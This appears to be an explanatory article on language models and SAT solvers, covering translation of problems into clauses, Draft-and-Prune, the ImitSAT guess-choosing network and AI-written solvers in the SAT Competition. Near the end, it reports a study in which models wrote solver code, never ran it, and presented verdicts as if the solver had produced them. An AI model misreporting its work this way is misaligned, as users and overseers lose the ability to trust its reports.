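The Tower of Hanoi results and the earlier SAT experiments together suggest five requirements:

- The model must look up clauses accurately. A move in Tower of Hanoi depends on three top disks, but a random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables near the threshold has about 427 clauses, and a new value makes a literal false in about six of them. A misreading that recurs, such as taking "or" for "and", would survive any number of votes.
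- Each step must restate the current assignment, and removing the old text as well guards against history entanglement.
- The state must record which guesses still have an untried alternative. Tower of Hanoi has nothing comparable. For DPLL, the marks on the decisions are enough.
- Checks must catch errors soon after they happen, and the search must be able to return to the last correct state.
- The token budget must cover the search and the checks. With 100 variables the formula alone takes about 1,700 tokens in compact notation. If every token of the 204,800-token run had its own call, as every move did in the 20-disk experiment, the calls would read about 350 million tokens before any voting.

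## Handing the search to a solver

A conventional solver meets all these requirements. MiniSat looks up clauses exactly, and its trail always holds the current assignment and the guesses it can still reverse. A language model that can call such a program does not have to search in text. It can translate the problem into clauses and leave the rest to the solver, supply only the guesses, or write the solver's code beforehand.

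### From a menu to a formula

Before testing R1 on ten-variable formulas, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues had tried translation in a 2024 workshop paper, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* They gave GPT-4 Turbo random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables, written as menus with guests' likes and dislikes. When the model had to choose the dishes itself, its accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. Accuracy was close to 100% at every clause density from 1 to 11 when the model only rewrote the menu as a formula in MiniSat's input format and MiniSat solved it.

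Translation involves no search. The model can translate each guest's tastes without considering the other guests, so a formula near the threshold is no harder to translate than any other. But these menus were also unusually easy to translate, because each guest's tastes already had the form of a single clause. The result therefore shows how much a solver helps when translation is close to copying. Hazra and colleagues add that in general a model would also have to recognise what kind of problem it has, and that the right solver would have to be available.

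### One reversed rule

Ordinary text is easier to get wrong. Suppose a shop needs staff for a Saturday, and a, b and c mean that Ana, Ben and Cleo work. Ana or Ben must be there to open up, which gives (a ∨ b). Ben works only if Cleo works, which gives (¬b ∨ c). A model that reads the second rule as "if Cleo works, Ben works" will write (¬c ∨ b) instead. Here is what a solver finds on two different Saturdays:

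| Saturday | Extra clauses | With (¬b ∨ c), as intended | With (¬c ∨ b), reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Cleo are away | (¬a), (¬c) | unsatisfiable | satisfiable: Ben works alone |
| Ben is away, Cleo is booked | (¬b), (c) | satisfiable: Ana and Cleo work | unsatisfiable |

The solver makes no mistake in any of the four cases. On the first Saturday it prints a schedule, and anyone who compares it with the shop's rules will see Ben working without Cleo. On the second Saturday it reports that no schedule exists, so there is no schedule to check. It can also supply a proof, which a proof checker will accept because the proof is correct for the clauses the solver received. The only way to find the error is to compare those clauses with the shop's rules. The contradiction comes from (c), (¬b) and (¬c ∨ b), and no shop rule corresponds to the third clause.

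*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which examines how models translate reasoning problems into Lean, lists the reversed implication as a type of error. It also lists a swapped connective, an added or dropped negation and, in problems with several statements, an omitted or invented premise. Part of the list comes from an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students, so people make many of the same mistakes. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found invented premises in legal reasoning too, where models added assumptions about harm that the source text did not support.

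### How often the program means something else

In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations fail on analytical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Each question gives a set of rules and several answer options. The model writes a program for the solver Z3, which finds which options fit the rules.

A translation can fail because the program does not run, or because it runs but encodes different rules. Ni and colleagues report the two separately. In the table, "usable" means that at least one program ran and, for their own method, also passed a test described below. All figures are for GPT-4, in per cent:

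| Method | Questions with a usable program | Right answers among those | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, a system from 2023 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 19.6 |
| Draft-and-Prune, one attempt | 43.3 | 84.1 | 36.4 |
| Draft-and-Prune, twenty attempts | 91.7 | 85.5 | 78.4 |

Logic-LM repairs programs using the solver's error messages. This can fix a program that doesn't run, but a program with a reversed rule produces no error message. Four in ten of the programs that ran gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 scored 35% on these questions by reasoning in text, which was better than Logic-LM did by translating them for a solver.

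Draft-and-Prune has the model write a plan in English that lists the people or objects involved and how each rule becomes a constraint, then write a program from the plan. The solver checks every answer option, and the method discards the program unless exactly one option fits. The method repeats this up to twenty times and takes a vote among the remaining programs. Without the one-option test, twenty attempts reached only 45.1%, so most of the gain came from discarding faulty translations.

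A wrong program passes the test if it leaves only one option and that option is wrong, and about one in seven of the final answers was still wrong. The test also depends on knowing that an exam question has one right answer. The shop's scheduling problem may have no solution, so a translation can't be rejected just because it leads to the answer "no schedule exists".

### A network that only chooses guesses

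Translation errors do not arise if the problem is already a formula. A network can then help the solver choose its next guess, the one part of the search that the DPLL rules leave open. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning*, trained a transformer called ImitSAT to help with this choice inside MiniSat.

The training data came from MiniSat's own runs, with the failed branches removed. Their program reads a run from start to finish, and whenever the solver backtracks, it deletes everything the solver has undone. Only the guesses that survived and the values they forced remain. For the first run on the running formula, which guessed x₁, failed and went on with ¬x₁, the shortened trace (without the pure-literal rule) would be:

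```
guess -1  3  2  4  5
```

A solver that follows such a trace on the same formula hardly ever runs into a conflict. Across the dataset, the replay used 4.3% as many propagations as MiniSat and produced 0.2% as many conflicts. This makes the trace good training data, but a solver has to finish a search to produce one.

The network trained on random 3-SAT formulas with 5 to 100 variables and densities between 4.1 and 4.4, each built around a chosen solution. Every guess in a shortened trace became a training example. The network received the formula in DIMACS notation and the trace up to that guess, and had to predict the next literal. It overfitted at first, so the researchers renumbered the variables at random and moved from small formulas to larger ones during training.

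When the trained network is in use, the solver shortens its current trail in the same way before each query, so the network never receives abandoned branches, much as Phua and colleagues' model received only the rebuilt state. The network makes three or five guesses per formula, and the solver makes the rest with its usual activity scores. If the network suggests a variable that already has a value, the solver ignores the suggestion. Propagation, clause learning and backtracking are unchanged. A bad guess can slow the search, but it cannot cause a wrong verdict, because the solver will reverse it like any other decision.

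These are the median numbers of propagations on new random formulas, as a percentage of MiniSat's:

| Variables | Replaying the shortened trace | ImitSAT, 3 guesses | ImitSAT, 5 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 57 | 75 | 73 |
| 16–30 | 39 | 83 | 77 |
| 31–60 | 21 | 75 | 75 |
| 61–100 | 10 | 78 | 80 |
| 100 | 3 | 76 | 83 |

ImitSAT saves about a quarter of MiniSat's propagations at most formula sizes. The gap between ImitSAT and the replay widens as formulas grow, and at 100 variables, making five guesses saved fewer propagations than making three. With three guesses, the network cut propagations by at least 1% on 60 to 69% of the formulas, depending on size. On the rest, it made little difference or increased them. At 100 variables, two earlier learned methods used, at best, 80% and 81% as many propagations as MiniSat.

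Although trained only on random formulas, the network also helped on some structured ones. On one family of parity problems, it needed 30% of MiniSat's propagations. On pigeonhole formulas, three guesses saved no propagations and five saved 18%. Even the replay needed 97% of MiniSat's propagations on these formulas, because every branch of an unsatisfiable formula ends in a conflict and resolution has no short refutation of pigeonhole formulas.

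Fewer propagations save time only if the network takes less time to run than the propagations it avoids. Propagation took 88.9% of MiniSat's time in these tests, so cutting it by a quarter saves about 22% of the total if nothing else changes. Plain MiniSat was faster on formulas with 16 to 60 variables, and ImitSAT was faster on those with 61 to 100. However, the tests used a version of MiniSat rewritten in Python, in which propagation is slow. With a compiled solver, the network would probably save time only on larger formulas, and industrial formulas can have millions of variables.

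### Solvers written by language models

A language model can improve a solver's code before the search starts, which avoids the overhead of calling the model during the search. AutoSAT, by Yiwen Sun and colleagues, has a language model write new heuristics for a clause-learning solver. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, and on 4 sets they beat Kissat, one of the strongest solvers available.

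By 2025 this approach had reached the top of the SAT Competition. Banff International Research Station's *SAT Solving* (2026), the record of a survey talk, describes the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, as "LLM-empowered". According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organisers gave AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers their own sub-tracks in every track in 2026. These solvers followed the same rules as the others but could not win the regular prizes.

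The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *LLM For Algorithm Design*, reported that an AI-tuned solver had to outperform the best solver made without AI to receive an award. The competition's description of the tracks lists an award for the best AI-tuned and the best AI-generated solver in each track but does not mention that condition. According to the article, a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology came first on satisfiable formulas in the parallel AI track. The team's system used language models to propose changes anywhere in the solver's code, scored each version on a computing cluster and recorded which changes helped on which formulas. The article mainly promotes this system and does not give the number of formulas solved, so the margin of victory is unclear.

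SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), from a Karlsruhe research group, reports that the winner of the main track solved 276 formulas, with up to 5,000 seconds for each. The group's own solver won the parallel track by solving 300 formulas, using 32 processor cores and up to 1,000 seconds per formula. The runner-up solved 282.

Coding agents have also written entire solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends SAT to formulas with arithmetic and other kinds of data. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), an agent built one from scratch that solved nearly as many problems as the established solvers z3 and cvc5, though only for a single theory. In *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026), an agent made about a thousand code changes over a month to build a linear arithmetic solver, which solved more problems than the winner of that category in the 2026 SMT competition. However, the agent's solver was tuned,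 while its rivals ran with their default settings. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* also could not rule out that the agent had reproduced code from existing solvers in its training data.

People can use AI-written solver code without trusting it if they check its answers. Under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single wrong answer or faulty proof disqualifies any program, whether a person or an AI wrote it. All tracks require a satisfying assignment with every "satisfiable" answer, but only the main track requires proofs for "unsatisfiable" ones, so the Huawei team's category needed none. Proofs are harder to produce than assignments. In *LLM2SMT*, they were the most difficult part of the project, because the agent had to write proofs that passed Lean's checks as well as solve the problem. It needed considerable human guidance, and its proofs still failed on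 some problems.

### Is there still a case for searching in text?

A model sometimes has no solver to call, but adding one to the software around it is usually easier than training the model to search reliably. The first version of MiniSat was only about 600 lines of code. Where no program can run, the model has to search in text and can handle only small formulas. Even GPT-5 ran out of time on most random formulas with 50 variables.

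A model may also fail to use a solver that is available in principle. In *Know Your Limits*, models wrote code for the solver but did not run it, then reported verdicts as if the solver had produced them. They answered that a statement followed from the text or contradicted it, but when the researchers ran the solver, it found neither. The software should therefore take the verdict directly from the solver's output, not from the model's account of it.

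A stronger argument against using a solver is that some problems are hard to formalise. A clause can't express whether a delay was "reasonable" until someone defines the word. A strong model may also gain nothing from translating a problem that has clear rules and needs only a short search. On the law school questions, Kimi-K2.5, from early 2026, scored 95.7% when reasoning in text and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune. DeepSeek R1, a year older, rose from 83.0% to 93.8%.

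But a model that reasons in text has to interpret the rules too, and its interpretation can change along the way. R1 and QwQ-32B explained a clause correctly, then treated "or" as "and" a few lines later. A written formula keeps one interpretation throughout the search, and people can inspect it before the search begins. However, a model reasoning in text can correct a misread rule partway through. A model that calls a solver can also correct its mistake by comparing the result with the original text and revising the clauses.

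Researchers also test reasoning by having language models search in text. In a workshop paper, Hazra and colleagues define reasoning as manipulating knowledge one already has to answer a new question. They took GPT-4's collapse near the threshold as evidence that language models mostly exploit statistical patterns, and thought larger models were unlikely to do much better there. R1 soon did, though both its size and its training were different. The collapse was therefore a limitation of the models of 2024, not of language models in general.

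The test is still useful because a script can check every line of a long argument about a formula, which is impossible for most arguments in ordinary language. It does not measure other reasoning abilities, such as recognising that a scheduling problem is a SAT problem and stating its rules correctly. Training a model to search better in text may not improve those abilities. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained, for example, became much better at solving formulas but no better at solving the same formulas told as stories.
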